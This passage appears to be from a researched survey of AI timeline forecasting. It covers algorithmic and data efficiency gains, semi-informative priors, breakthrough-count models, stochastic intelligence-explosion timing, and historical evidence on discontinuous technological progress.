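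Patel and Han (2026) compared the gains from better data and better model-building recipes in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe and a public collection of text. They trained models on different pairings of recipe and text with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

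Patel and Han found that the two kinds of improvement contributed to benchmark scores mostly independently, but the compute savings do not multiply. Moving from the 2019 recipe and text to the 2025 versions of both improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold gives 44-fold. This matches the pattern in the ablations and is another reason not to estimate a trend by multiplying separate gains.

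The result conflicts less with the work of Gundlach and colleagues than it may seem to. The earliest recipe is for GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so the result doesn't cover the switch from LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same collection of web text, so better data could not affect their curves. The two studies overlap on refinements to the transformer, which in both saved fairly little compute at small scale.

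Better data may matter less in the largest models. Patel and Han suggest that a small network can learn only part of its training data, so the selection matters more than it does for a large network, which can learn almost everything. They also suggest that heavy filtering leaves too little text for a very long training run. However, Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that improvement more easily than methods whose advantage depends on scale.

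They also doubt that research on architecture should be measured by compute savings. Much of that research made larger training runs possible by keeping them stable and fitting them into memory. Such an innovation saves no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where the old recipe works well. At the scale where the old recipe breaks down, extra compute does not help it, so the savings have no finite value.

These results divide A into three sources of progress with different prospects. Gains from filtering can't continue forever because the stock of text is limited, although new or synthetic data might extend them. Refinements to the training recipe have brought modest gains. The third source is new architectures, and a forecaster can learn almost nothing about when the next one will come from a steady rate fitted to all of A.

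### When the old method is a poor unit

In its paper on the size of a software intelligence explosion, Forethought considers how thirty years of AI progress could happen in one year. It thinks a major paradigm shift is a more likely route than thirty orders of magnitude of efficiency gains, and describes this shift as bringing massive progress without much increase in effective compute. This seems contradictory, because better capabilities at the same physical compute are supposed to count as more effective compute.

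Whether a new architecture can be measured in effective compute depends on the unit. Davidson illustrates the problem with a hypothetical paradigm in which each doubling of compute improves capabilities as much as a thousandfold increase does today. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so the ratio q/p in the formula for f(C) would be about 10. This is far more extreme than any recorded switch. For the switch from LSTMs to early transformers, the ratio was 1.33, so doubling transformer compute was equivalent to multiplying LSTM compute by about 2.5.

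Suppose the new architecture in the invented example appears tomorrow and only equals today's best methods at 10²⁷ FLOP. A year later, physical compute has grown fourfold. In the old units, effective compute has grown a millionfold. This covers all six orders of magnitude, so the capability arrives after one year instead of six. In the new paradigm's units, effective compute has grown only fourfold and the algorithms have not improved.

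If researchers then made the new algorithms ten times as efficient, that would be 3.3 more doublings, or another ten orders of magnitude in the old units. This would equal a decade of progress at the recent pace of about tenfold a year.

Both ways of counting are correct as long as the requirement uses the same units. The requirement is 10³³ FLOP with the old methods and 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP with the new ones. Forecasters go wrong if they measure the new design's gain only at launch and apply that multiplier to every later training run. Here the gain at launch is 1, so their forecast would not change. Developers can't measure the slope from a single training run. They need runs of several sizes, and forecasters outside the company need to see the results.

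The same problem is most extreme when the old design's loss levels off at a plateau and the new design's loss can fall below it. As the new design's loss approaches that plateau, f(C) rises without limit. With the LSTM's exponent, halving the remaining distance to a plateau takes about 31,000 times as much compute, so f(C) would exceed any conceivable budget well before it became infinite. Below the plateau, f(C) is undefined, as Gundlach and colleagues note.

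They found no sign of this in LSTMs. When they let the floor vary in their fits, it was near 1.9 for the LSTM and both transformers. But average loss on short passages could hide a plateau in a particular skill, especially one that requires keeping track of a long text.

A forecaster can allow for such a case by giving each paradigm its own compute requirement. The old paradigm's requirement may be infinite, as in the last row of Cotra's table, while the new paradigm's may be lower than the compute developers already own. In that case, the date depends on when someone finds the new design and how long it takes to train a large model with it, rather than on how fast effective compute grows.

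## Models in which progress arrives in jumps

When a forecast depends on someone finding a new design, the forecaster needs a model of discovery. The few such models that exist treat discovery as random, with odds that depend on how long researchers have tried, how many breakthroughs they still need, or how good their AI already is.

### One success after many failures

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines a person who has been isolated since AI research began in 1956 and knows only how much effort went into the field each year and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asks what this person could reasonably predict about when AGI will arrive, and treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance p of producing it.

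Laplace's rule of succession is the classic tool for this kind of problem. It initially treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely for p, the chance of success in each trial. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2). By 2020, AI research had failed to produce AGI for 64 years, so the rule gives a chance of 1/66 for the next year and about 20 percent for AGI by 2036. Davidson rejected this answer because the same rule would have given a 50 percent chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91 percent in the first ten. Counting months instead of years as trials raises the ten-year figure to 99 percent.

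His own version lets the forecaster choose the starting point:

chance of success on the next trial = 1 / (N + n/v)

The chance on the first trial is 1/N, n is the number of failures since, and v measures how firmly the forecaster holds the initial guess. Suppose the guess is 1/100 and fifty years pass without success. With v at 1, the yearly chance falls to 1/150. With v at 0.1 it falls to 1/600, and with v at 10 only to 1/105. Davidson thought 1/600 was an overreaction, since fifty failures are not very surprising if the yearly chance was 1/100. He preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1.

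For AGI, Davidson's central guess for the starting yearly chance was 1/300, with v set to 1. Sixty-four years without AGI, through 2020, lower that chance to 1/364. The chance of 16 more such years is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which equals 363/379, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2 percent. Six more years without AGI, through 2026, lower the yearly chance only to 1/370. The calculation leaves out anything AI systems learned to do in those six years, because its only evidence about results is that nobody has built AGI. Davidson listed this among its weaknesses.

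The forecast depends almost entirely on the 1/300, which Davidson reached by comparison with other kinds of discovery. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. Eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved took a median of 75 years, but that list leaves out fields that failed. Davidson called all his comparisons fairly weak. He favored a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, which puts the chance of AGI by 2036 between 1.5 and 9 percent.

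Davidson also tried defining a trial by research inputs instead of calendar years. One version counted each 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI as a trial, and another counted growth in the compute used for the largest systems. Both inputs were rising fast, so each coming year would contain more trials than a typical past year. This raised the central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 to 8 percent with researcher-years and 15 percent with compute. Davidson then combined all three versions, allowed a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100.

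A LessWrong reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's 2022 explanation of the framework, called it useless, arguing that AI research had no clear first trial and that the odds of such a trial would have no bearing on later ones. Davidson's method largely avoids the first problem. He sets N by asking how likely success was within, say, the first 20 years, so the length of a trial hardly matters. The second problem is harder to avoid because the formula assumes that p never changes. Davidson argued that his results depend much more on the inputs than on this assumption.

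The formula combines both kinds of uncertainty from the coin example. The forecaster doesn't know p, and even someone who did couldn't predict the year of success. The formula isn't specific to AGI, so a forecaster could also use it for the next architectural advance as large as the transformer, counting nine years of failure since 2017. Laplace's starting point (N = 2) gives a 23 percent chance of such an advance within three years, close to the 25 percent that Scott Alexander got from Lindy's Law. A forecaster who in 2017 would have given even odds of one within 19 years (N = 20) gets 10 percent, so nine years of evidence are too few to make the two forecasts agree.

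Each trial in Davidson's basic model either produces AGI or changes nothing, so the model doesn't represent partial progress or breakthroughs of different sizes. He also tried versions in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In these versions, the chance of AGI starts near zero, climbs to a peak and slowly declines. After a few decades, it is within a factor of two of the chance in the single-step model, because the forecaster can't tell how many steps remain and there might be only one.

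### Counting the breakthroughs still needed

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, wanted to know how households would save if they expected AI to take over their jobs, and needed a distribution of arrival dates for the calculation. In this economic model, transformative AI arrives once researchers have made n breakthroughs. Each month is a trial with a chance p of producing one. If p and n were known, the chance that the last breakthrough comes in month t would be

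P(t) = C(t − 1, n − 1) × pⁿ × (1 − p)^(t − n)

The last two factors give the probability of a particular sequence of n successes and t − n failures. C(t − 1, n − 1) counts the ways to place the first n − 1 successes among the first t − 1 months.

For the same average date, needing several breakthroughs instead of one makes very early and very late dates less likely, because slow and fast waits partly cancel. For example, one breakthrough that takes ten years on average has the same average date as five in sequence that take two years each on average. But the single breakthrough has an 18 percent chance of coming within two years, while all five have a 0.4 percent chance. After 20 years, the chance of still waiting is 14 percent for the single breakthrough and 3 percent for the five.

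Maresca treats p and n as uncertain. The number of breakthroughs, n, can be any whole number within a limited range, and p follows a beta distribution, which Davidson also used. The result is a negative beta-binomial distribution, which has the same form as Davidson's model when n is fixed at 1. Maresca lets p vary because some breakthroughs are harder than others. But in its standard form, the distribution applies a single value of p to all n breakthroughs, so it represents uncertainty about how hard the whole problem is. This weakens the canceling, because a low p makes all five breakthroughs slow to arrive.

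The households in the model learn only that transformative AI hasn't arrived yet. Maresca suggests extending the model so that they also count the breakthroughs made so far. In the five-breakthrough example, after five years without transformative AI, someone who can't see the breakthroughs expects to wait another 5.7 years. Someone who can see them expects to wait two years if researchers have made four, and ten if they have made none. In practice, it is hard to know which advances to count.

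Maresca chose the parameters to reproduce Cotra's later forecasts and those on the prediction platform Metaculus, and treated any probability of transformative AI arriving after 60 years as probability that it never arrives. The model therefore provides no independent evidence about the date. It also provides none about n, because different combinations of n and p can produce similar curves. It is mainly useful for turning beliefs about how many breakthroughs are missing, and how hard they are, into a forecast.

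The Median Group based its timeline model on a record of past discoveries. The model assumes that AGI needs some total number of insights, meaning advances in understanding that improve AI without more resources. According to Epoch AI's review of forecasting models, the group counted discoveries since 1945 that seemed at least as significant as the LSTM and fitted a straight line to the running total. The user then supplies a probability distribution for the share of the necessary insights that researchers have already found.

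If researchers find the necessary insights at a constant rate, the time remaining depends on the share they have found in the 81 years since 1945. If they have found half, the rest will take another 81 years, and if they have found nine-tenths, the rest will take nine. Nobody knows the share, so the model by default uses a Pareto distribution, whose fat tail allows for the possibility that researchers have found only a tiny fraction. The review reports probabilities of 4 percent by 2030, 8 percent by 2050 and 15 percent by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. A median that late implies at least even odds, under the model, that researchers have found less than a tenth of the necessary insights.

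Epoch AI's staff gave this model only 3 percent of their total weight for model-based forecasts, compared with 50 percent for Cotra's and 28 percent for Davidson's. Epoch AI notes that the model's straight-line forecast is too optimistic if researchers found the easy insights first, and too pessimistic if growing investment speeds up discovery. The forecast also has discoveries arriving at a steady rate rather than at random, so all its uncertainty comes from the share of insights already found. Finally, the model counts every insight above the level of the LSTM equally, even if one is a hundred times more valuable than another.

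### Improvements that bring the next one sooner

Unlike these models, the one by Li and colleagues lets a breakthrough speed up later research. They start from the smooth equation for fully automated research and replace its continuous growth with separate improvements that arrive at random.

Each improvement multiplies A by 1 + h, so h is 0.01 for a 1 percent gain and 9 for a tenfold gain. The arrival rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), and the exponent is 0.39 with the values from Chan and colleagues' example. Each improvement therefore multiplies the arrival rate by ρ = (1 + h)^0.39, so later improvements arrive 2.45 times as often after a tenfold gain.

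Let m be the average wait for the first improvement. The actual wait is m × e₀, where e₀ is a random number from an exponential distribution with an average of 1. This distribution describes waiting for an event that is equally likely at every moment, however long one has already waited. After the first improvement the average wait shrinks to m/ρ, after the second to m/ρ², and so on. The total time until A becomes infinite is

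T = m × (e₀ + e₁/ρ + e₂/ρ² + …)

Each e is a separate random draw. With tenfold improvements, the first four waits average 15.0, 6.1, 2.5 and 1.0 months, and the infinite series of waits adds up to an average of 25.2 months. Li and colleagues call T the explosion time.

They proved that random jumps in this model can change the date of an explosion but not whether one happens. If r is above 1, A is certain to reach infinity, and if r is 1 or less, it never does, whatever the size of the improvements. This result assumes that the arrival rate rises without limit. If the rate leveled off, there would be no explosion.

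### How jump size spreads out the date

To compare jumps of different sizes, Li and colleagues used the same initial pace of progress, an average of one doubling every 4.5 months, so larger jumps are rarer. The first column of waits in the table follows from that choice, and the rest are their results with r known to be 1.386.

| Each improvement multiplies A by | Average first wait | Average explosion time | 5–95% range | Chance within 12 months |
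|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 2 days | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | practically zero |
| 1.1 | 19 days | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 2 | 4.5 months | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| 10 | 15 months | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

With 1 percent improvements, the total is the sum of hundreds of short waits, whose random variations largely cancel out, so the model behaves almost exactly like the smooth equation. With tenfold jumps, the first wait alone accounts for about 60 percent of the average total, so a short first wait brings an early explosion, and later waits cannot make up for a long one. Larger jumps therefore make both very early and very late dates more likely.

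The 19 months in Chan and colleagues' example is the average if each improvement doubles A, and the range runs from under 10 months to almost 32. Smooth accelerating curves have produced misleadingly exact dates before. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted one to world population, and it reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026.

Making the jumps even larger does not keep raising the chance of an early explosion. If every improvement were as large as Gundlach and colleagues' 352-fold estimate for the transformer, the first would arrive after 38 months on average. The chance of an explosion within a year would be 18 percent, slightly lower than with tenfold jumps, because the larger gains would no longer make up for being rarer.

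The column for 12 months also depends on how large jumps are compared with small ones. Holding the number of doublings fixed suits forecasters, who count progress in orders of magnitude. But Li and colleagues point out that the average amount added to A could be held fixed instead. A tenfold jump adds nine times the current A, so under this rule it has to be much rarer, with a first wait of 58 months. The average explosion time is then more than eight years, and the chance of an explosion within a year falls from 20 percent to 0.3 percent. The standard deviation for tenfold jumps is still 65 percent of the average, compared with 4 percent for 1 percent improvements.

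That relative spread also stays the same as the explosion approaches, even if the forecaster knows r and h exactly. Suppose each improvement doubles A. At the start, the forecaster expects the explosion in 19 months. If six months pass without an improvement, the expected remaining time is still 19 months, because the chance of an improvement in the next month doesn't depend on how long the wait has already been. The predicted date has therefore slipped by six months. When the improvement comes, the expected remaining time drops to 14.5 months, and the uncertainty in months shrinks by the same proportion.

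### Unequal jumps

Real progress mixes small improvements with occasional large ones. Li and colleagues derived formulas for the average and spread of the explosion time that work for any mixture of improvement sizes. Suppose half of progress, counted in orders of magnitude, comes from 1 percent improvements and half from tenfold jumps, with the same initial pace as before. The tenfold jumps come once every 30 months at first, and small improvements outnumber them by about 230 to 1. The formulas give an average explosion time of 20 months and a standard deviation of 37 percent of the average, almost the same relative spread as if every improvement doubled A. A long record of small, regular gains would therefore be poor evidence that the explosion date is predictable.

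For a given average explosion time and current arrival rate, the explosion date is most predictable when all improvements are the same size. Li and colleagues solved one fat-tailed case exactly, showing that if improvement sizes follow a Lomax distribution, the explosion time follows a gamma distribution.

A fat-tailed case with the same first wait (4.5 months) and average explosion time (19 months) as the row for doublings shows the effect. Half of its improvements multiply A by less than 1.74, about one in 18 by at least ten, and about one in 330 by at least a hundred. The average improvement is worth 1.15 doublings. Compared with the row for doublings, the 5–95 percent range of explosion times widens from 9.7–31.9 months to 6.7–36.3 months, and the chance of an explosion within a year rises from 14 to 24 percent. A forecaster who ignores the tail can therefore badly underestimate the chance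 of an early explosion, even if they are right about the average date.

### When r may be close to 1

All these figures are for a known value of r. If r is uncertain and might be only slightly above 1, very long waits become much more likely, because each wait may be barely shorter than the last.

Li and colleagues showed that if values of r just above 1 are possible, then for large t the chance that the explosion takes longer than t falls only in proportion to 1/t. This makes the average waiting time infinite, even counting only futures in which an explosion happens. They illustrated this with a distribution for r that matches the 90 percent interval from 0.727 to 2.094 and gives a 74 percent chance that r is above 1. In those cases, the smooth equation gives a median wait of 17.3 months, but a 15 percent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 percent chance of waiting more than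 ten.

Random timing produces far fewer long delays than uncertainty about r does. With r known to be 1.386, the chance of waiting more than five years is about 1 in 7,000 if each improvement doubles A, and only 4 percent even if each multiplies it by ten. Uncertainty about r also produces early dates without any jumps, since the smooth equation reaches infinity within a year in about a third of the cases with r above 1. On these numbers, knowing r exactly would reduce the spread of dates more than knowing the jump size, unless the jumps were very large.

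### The missing jump size

Li and colleagues present their numbers as illustrations of their theorems, not as forecasts of AI development. The times in the table are measured from the point when AI does all the research, so they are not calendar dates. The model leaves out shortages of compute or data, as well as the delays that Ord emphasizes. Any fixed delay would keep A from ever reaching infinity.

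They also describe h as a free parameter without a direct empirical counterpart. Its value matters because, in the table, the same r and initial pace give a range of less than three months with 1 percent improvements and more than four years with tenfold ones. Davidson's and Maresca's models don't need a jump size, since they only estimate when researchers will have succeeded, but they can't be used to estimate how much a partial breakthrough would speed up progress.

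Measuring h would require deciding what counts as one improvement, and that choice changes the forecast. A doubling of A might come from one discovery or from ten discoveries worth about 7 percent each. The wait for one discovery has a standard deviation equal to its average, while the total wait for ten has a standard deviation of about a third of its average. A chart of efficiency by year could look the same in both cases. If the transformer's 352-fold advantage came from several ideas that researchers found separately, its arrival was more predictable than a single jump of that size would have been.

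## Evidence on how often breakthroughs come and how large they are

The research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) called sudden progress a particular challenge for modelers and pointed them to studies of other technologies. Those studies cover far more history than AI has, but forecasters have to convert the results before using them to estimate how often AI breakthroughs arrive or how their sizes are distributed.

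### Jumps in the history of technology

In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020), the research group AI Impacts searched 38 trends, from building heights to particle accelerator energies, for cases where a technology leapt ahead of its trend. For each data point, the researchers extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years early the new value had come. If a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year, a value of 800 today is 100 years of progress in five years, so it is 95 years early. They called a jump large if it came at least 100 years early, and robust if they judged that it clearly broke from a well-formed trend.

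*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes ten events that produced large, robust jumps, including the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, nuclear weapons and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Some famous inventions are not among the ten, such as penicillin, which caused no jump in the trend of syphilis deaths.

The average trend had one large, robust jump per thousand years. These jumps still accounted for about 14 percent of all progress, because each was equal to a century or more of progress. AI Impacts treats its rates as loose upper limits because its researchers chose trends they suspected of containing jumps.

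These figures are hard to apply to AI because AI algorithms improve so fast. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how often the compute needed for a given performance halves, ranging from every six to every eight months. That is a gain of 2.8-fold to fourfold a year. At that pace, a jump worth ten years of progress, the smallest AI Impacts counted, would be a gain of between 33,000-fold and a million-fold. The estimated 352-fold gain from the transformer is worth only four to six years, so it would not have been counted. A jump worth 100 years would be a gain of at least 45 orders of magnitude, which is more than the gap between a single arithmetic operation and Cotra's evolution anchor.

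In fields that improved slowly, even a small jump could equal centuries of progress at the previous rate. The first non-stop transatlantic flight was about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liner, and ships had gained speed so gradually that this counted as 351 years of progress. In AI, a fourfold gain takes little more than a year.

Years of progress are a useful unit for forecasters because they measure how far a jump moves the date. But the gains that matter most for AI forecasts, from tenfold to a thousandfold, equal about two to seven years of progress, and AI Impacts did not count jumps that small. Its rate of 0.001 a year is therefore not evidence that a breakthrough comparable to the transformer happens only once in a thousand years.

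The study included two AI trends, and neither jumped ten years ahead. Computer chess improved so smoothly that a 2008 program stands out for being four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, which made deep learning popular, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, although that trend covered just two years of competitions. The transformer's gain is worth about four years of progress at today's pace, similar to the chess program's lead.

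### What the historical jumps suggest about size

AI Impacts found 88 jumps of at least ten years, and 39 of them were worth at least 100. If sizes follow a Pareto distribution, the chance that a jump exceeds s years is

P(size > s) = (10/s)^α

and these counts give an α of about 0.35. With α below 1, the tail is so fat that the average size is infinite. Among the 20 robust jumps, 14 were large, which implies an even fatter tail.

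The real tail of jump sizes is probably thinner, because large jumps are easier to recognize as robust and because even a modest improvement counts as a huge jump where a trend was nearly flat for centuries. The measured size of a jump also depends on the trend line chosen. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of an accelerating curve, which fits the earlier ships better. Similarly, a forecaster who expects AI progress to accelerate could count fewer jumps than one who expects steady exponential growth.

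Grace lists the full distribution of step sizes, including small steps, as a question for further work. Modelers need that distribution because data on large jumps alone doesn't show how much ordinary progress happens between them.

Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change of rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 kelvin a year after it. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If the pattern holds for AI, modelers who add a jump to A and then return to the old growth rate will underestimate a breakthrough's effect.

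AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that the default chance of a large jump is quite low, and that the arguments for AGI being an exception are uncompelling, "but not decisively so". It bases the default on about five verified jumps, each equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. By 2020 AI Impacts had found 15 robust jumps of that size, and Katja Grace wrote that jumps had turned out to be more common than she had thought.

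### Progress across families of algorithms

Algorithms are a closer comparison than ships and bridges. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traces 113 families of algorithms through 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. Each family contains exact solutions to one problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route through a network. Sherry and Thompson counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem than that of earlier algorithms.

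The families averaged 1.44 improvements after their first algorithm. Nearly half improved little or not at all, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average. In the fastest-improving families, researchers typically replaced a method whose running time grew exponentially with one that stayed practical for large problems. For problems with a million items, the median family improved by 15 percent a year.

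In the 1970s, researchers improved 34 percent of the algorithm families they already knew. If improvements arrive at random, each family had about a 4 percent chance of being improved in any given year, or one improvement every 24 years on average. The rate fell in later decades, perhaps because some algorithms were already as good as they could be, or because the easy ideas had run out.

Sherry and Thompson describe these improvements as "large, but infrequent", in contrast to the smooth progress of computer chips. Their method makes this finding more likely because it ignores improvements that speed up an algorithm by the same factor, such as three, at every problem size. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), the survey that Cotra consulted, found mostly incremental gains that form a fairly smooth curve over several years. A developer who trains language models benefits from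 both kinds of improvement, so we can't determine how jumpy A should be from either record.

In both fields, though, large advances bring greater gains on large problems. For finding the nearest match to an item in a collection, the total improvement is 15-fold for a collection of a hundred items and about four-million-fold for one of a hundred million. The transformer's lead over the LSTM also grows with scale. A distribution of AI breakthrough sizes therefore has to specify the amount of compute it applies to.

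### One transformer in ten years

AI's own record contains very few breakthroughs for a forecaster to count. Suppose the transformer is the only breakthrough of its size in ten years, and such breakthroughs arrive at random at a constant rate of λ a year. The obvious estimate of λ is 0.1, but other rates could easily have produced the same record.

If λ is very low, even one breakthrough is surprising. The chance of at least one in ten years is

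1 − e^(−10λ)

which is 5 percent when λ is 0.005. If λ is very high, seeing only one is surprising. The chance of at most one is

(1 + 10λ) × e^(−10λ)

which is 5 percent when λ is 0.47. The 90 percent interval therefore runs from 0.005 to 0.47, or from one breakthrough every two centuries to one every two years. The chance of another within three years is 1.5 percent at the low end and 76 percent at the high end.

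A longer record would narrow this range slowly. Five breakthroughs in fifty years would still give an interval of 0.04 to 0.21 per year.

Even this wide interval assumes that the forecaster chose the ten years without knowing what was in them, but people look at this decade because it contains the transformer. Suppose the true rate is one breakthrough per century, and a forecaster draws a ten-year window around one. The window contains that breakthrough plus an average of 0.1 others, so the estimated rate averages 0.11 a year, which is 11 times the true rate. The relative bias is much smaller when breakthroughs are common. At a true rate of 0.3 a year, the estimate averages 0.4.

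One correction is to leave out the transformer and count only later breakthroughs. If none of its size has arrived in the nine years since, the upper limit on the rate is 0.33 a year and there is no lower limit. The forecaster can rule out an average of one breakthrough every two years, but not a rate close to zero.

### Reasoning models as a second case

Reasoning models are one candidate for an advance of that size since 2017. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, a 2025 Epoch AI post by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, estimates the compute-equivalent gain of reasoning models over ordinary ones.

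Ho and Berg estimated how much more pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model's benchmark score. They fitted an S-curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models at different amounts of pretraining compute, found the compute at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score, and divided it by what the ordinary model had used. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, OpenAI's o1 improved on GPT-4o by as much as a roughly ninefold increase in pretraining compute would have. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, their central estimate was about tenfold, with a range from 1 to 100. A tenfold gain is equivalent to about two years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

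Part of this gain comes from using more compute to answer each question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated 10 to 20 times as much text when it reasoned at length, and longer reasoning and better training each accounted for roughly half of its gain. Ho and Berg also had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. Their estimate could be too low because they left out other improvements in pretraining.

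Ho and Berg thought the gain from reasoning training was plausibly larger than the transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. That ranking now looks doubtful because Gundlach and colleagues have since published a much higher figure for the transformer. Reasoning training also helps unevenly, with essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg checked.

Counting reasoning models as breakthroughs raises the estimated arrival rate and lowers the typical size. The table shows how much the estimate depends on this choice and on whether the forecaster counts the transformer.

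| Smallest gain that counts | Events counted | Estimated yearly rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | Transformer, in ten years | 0.1 | 0.005 to 0.47 |
| 100-fold | None in the nine years since | 0 | 0 to 0.33 |
| 10-fold | Transformer and reasoning models, in ten years | 0.2 | 0.04 to 0.63 |
| 10-fold | Reasoning models, in the nine years since | 0.11 | 0.006 to 0.53 |

The distribution of breakthrough sizes is even less certain. If researchers have made two advances of at least tenfold, and one exceeded a hundredfold, the share of such advances that exceed a hundredfold could be anywhere from 2.5 to 97.5 percent. Two events are too few to show whether the distribution has a fat tail. Reasoning models also made later progress faster, which fits the pattern Grace noticed, and a single multiplier does not capture that pattern.

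### Why general capability might improve smoothly

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, bases part of its safety plan on "approximate continuity", the assumption that gradual increases in compute and research effort will not produce large, sudden jumps in general AI capability. Progress could still be extremely fast in calendar time if AI took over research, because these inputs would then grow quickly too. Shah and colleagues write that AI progress has not looked discontinuous enough for a jump from chatbots to a system that replaces all human work.

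The historical data give some support to the idea that jumps are rarer where people are already trying hard to improve something. Trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, fired shells about 25 times as high as the previous record, but it was inaccurate and carried little explosive. Perhaps someone could have built it earlier but nobody wanted to. AI developers badly want cheaper training, so they are unlikely to have missed a simple hundredfold gain.

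But heavy investment can also cause a jump. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had previously spent on explosives research. Grace leaves open whether effort makes jumps less likely.

Averaging across skills is another reason to expect smooth progress. Suppose general capability depends equally on ten separate skills, and researchers make a hundredfold advance on each skill about once a decade, at independent times. Each advance raises the average by 0.2 orders of magnitude. Over a decade, expected total progress is two orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of about 0.6. If instead a single design improves all ten skills a hundredfold at once, also about once a decade, expected progress is the same, but the standard deviation is two orders of magnitude and there is a 37 percent chance of no advance in a given decade.

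Transformers are closer to the single-design case, since developers now use them for text, images, sound and much else. Averaging across skills smooths out advances specific to one skill, but not an advance in the method they all share.

Bottlenecks can also keep progress gradual. If the weakest skill limits capability, a hundredfold advance in any other skill has no immediate effect, and an advance in the weakest helps only until a different skill becomes the limit. But progress on the other skills can build up in the meantime, which is how Grace explains the transatlantic flight. If the Wright brothers' plane of 1903 had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend set by ships. Planes became faster for another 16 years before one had the range to cross without stopping, so the first nonstop flight added all that extra speed to the record at once.

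AI could have a bottleneck of this kind. Kokotajlo thought it plausible that current systems mainly lack the ability to keep learning on the job. If so, a method that supplied this ability would combine with everything they already do well, and could cause a larger jump in capabilities than its difficulty would suggest.

### The case for a missing paradigm

People who expect a much better paradigm often argue from the human brain that AI developers have enough compute but lack the right method. Cotra estimates that a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP from birth to age 32, only a few times the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Training runs have grown far larger since then, so developers have had that much compute for several years without producing a system that learns as efficiently as a person.

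A brain does not start from nothing, because evolution shaped it over hundreds of millions of years. But the human genome holds only about 750 million bytes, so whatever evolution supplied must fit into a compact description. In principle, someone could write such a description without repeating evolution's search for it.

This is good evidence that a far better method exists, but weak evidence about when anyone will find it. People have been doing AI research for 70 years without finding one. If the chance of finding one had been the same every year, that record would put it at no more than about 4 percent a year. Far more people work on AI now than in 1956, so the current chance could be higher. Davidson's estimate was also higher when he counted research effort instead of years.

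Superconductors are a useful precedent for overturning an accepted limit. Physicists understood the leading theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found an unexpected ceramic that worked at around that temperature, and a year later a related one worked above 90. A widely accepted limit on what transformers can do, or on how efficient learning can be, might turn out to be wrong in the same way. Still, many basic discoveries never cause a jump. Grace mentions a list of about 70 major scientific advances in the 20th century, and only a few of them appear among her cases.

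The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which a large group of experts prepared for governments, describes sudden, broad improvements in algorithms as rare but impossible to rule out, and the evidence as highly limited. It also predicts a delay between a breakthrough and its effects, because small experiments may not reveal a method's advantage and engineers may have to adapt the method to existing chips and software. If current AI needs a major conceptual breakthrough to overcome its limitations, the report says, that could take many years.

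Researchers might publish an idea years before anyone trains a large model with it, so the arrival rate can mean either the rate of new ideas or the rate of much better models. A forecaster who uses the rate of new ideas should add a waiting time before A rises. The rate of much better models already includes this delay.

### Whether AI is changing the rate

All these estimates describe research by people, but AI now does part of that research. METR concluded that AI has probably sped up progress at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. The size of the acceleration is less certain, ranging from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4-fold when the comparison includes other companies' models.

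If breakthroughs sped up in proportion to ordinary progress, a twofold acceleration would raise their arrival rate from 0.1 to 0.2 a year, a small change compared with an interval whose ends differ by a factor of more than 90. But breakthroughs may not speed up that much. Grace found no obvious increase in the rate of jumps since 1800, despite the enormous growth of research, and seven of the nine robust events since 1900 had happened by 1960.

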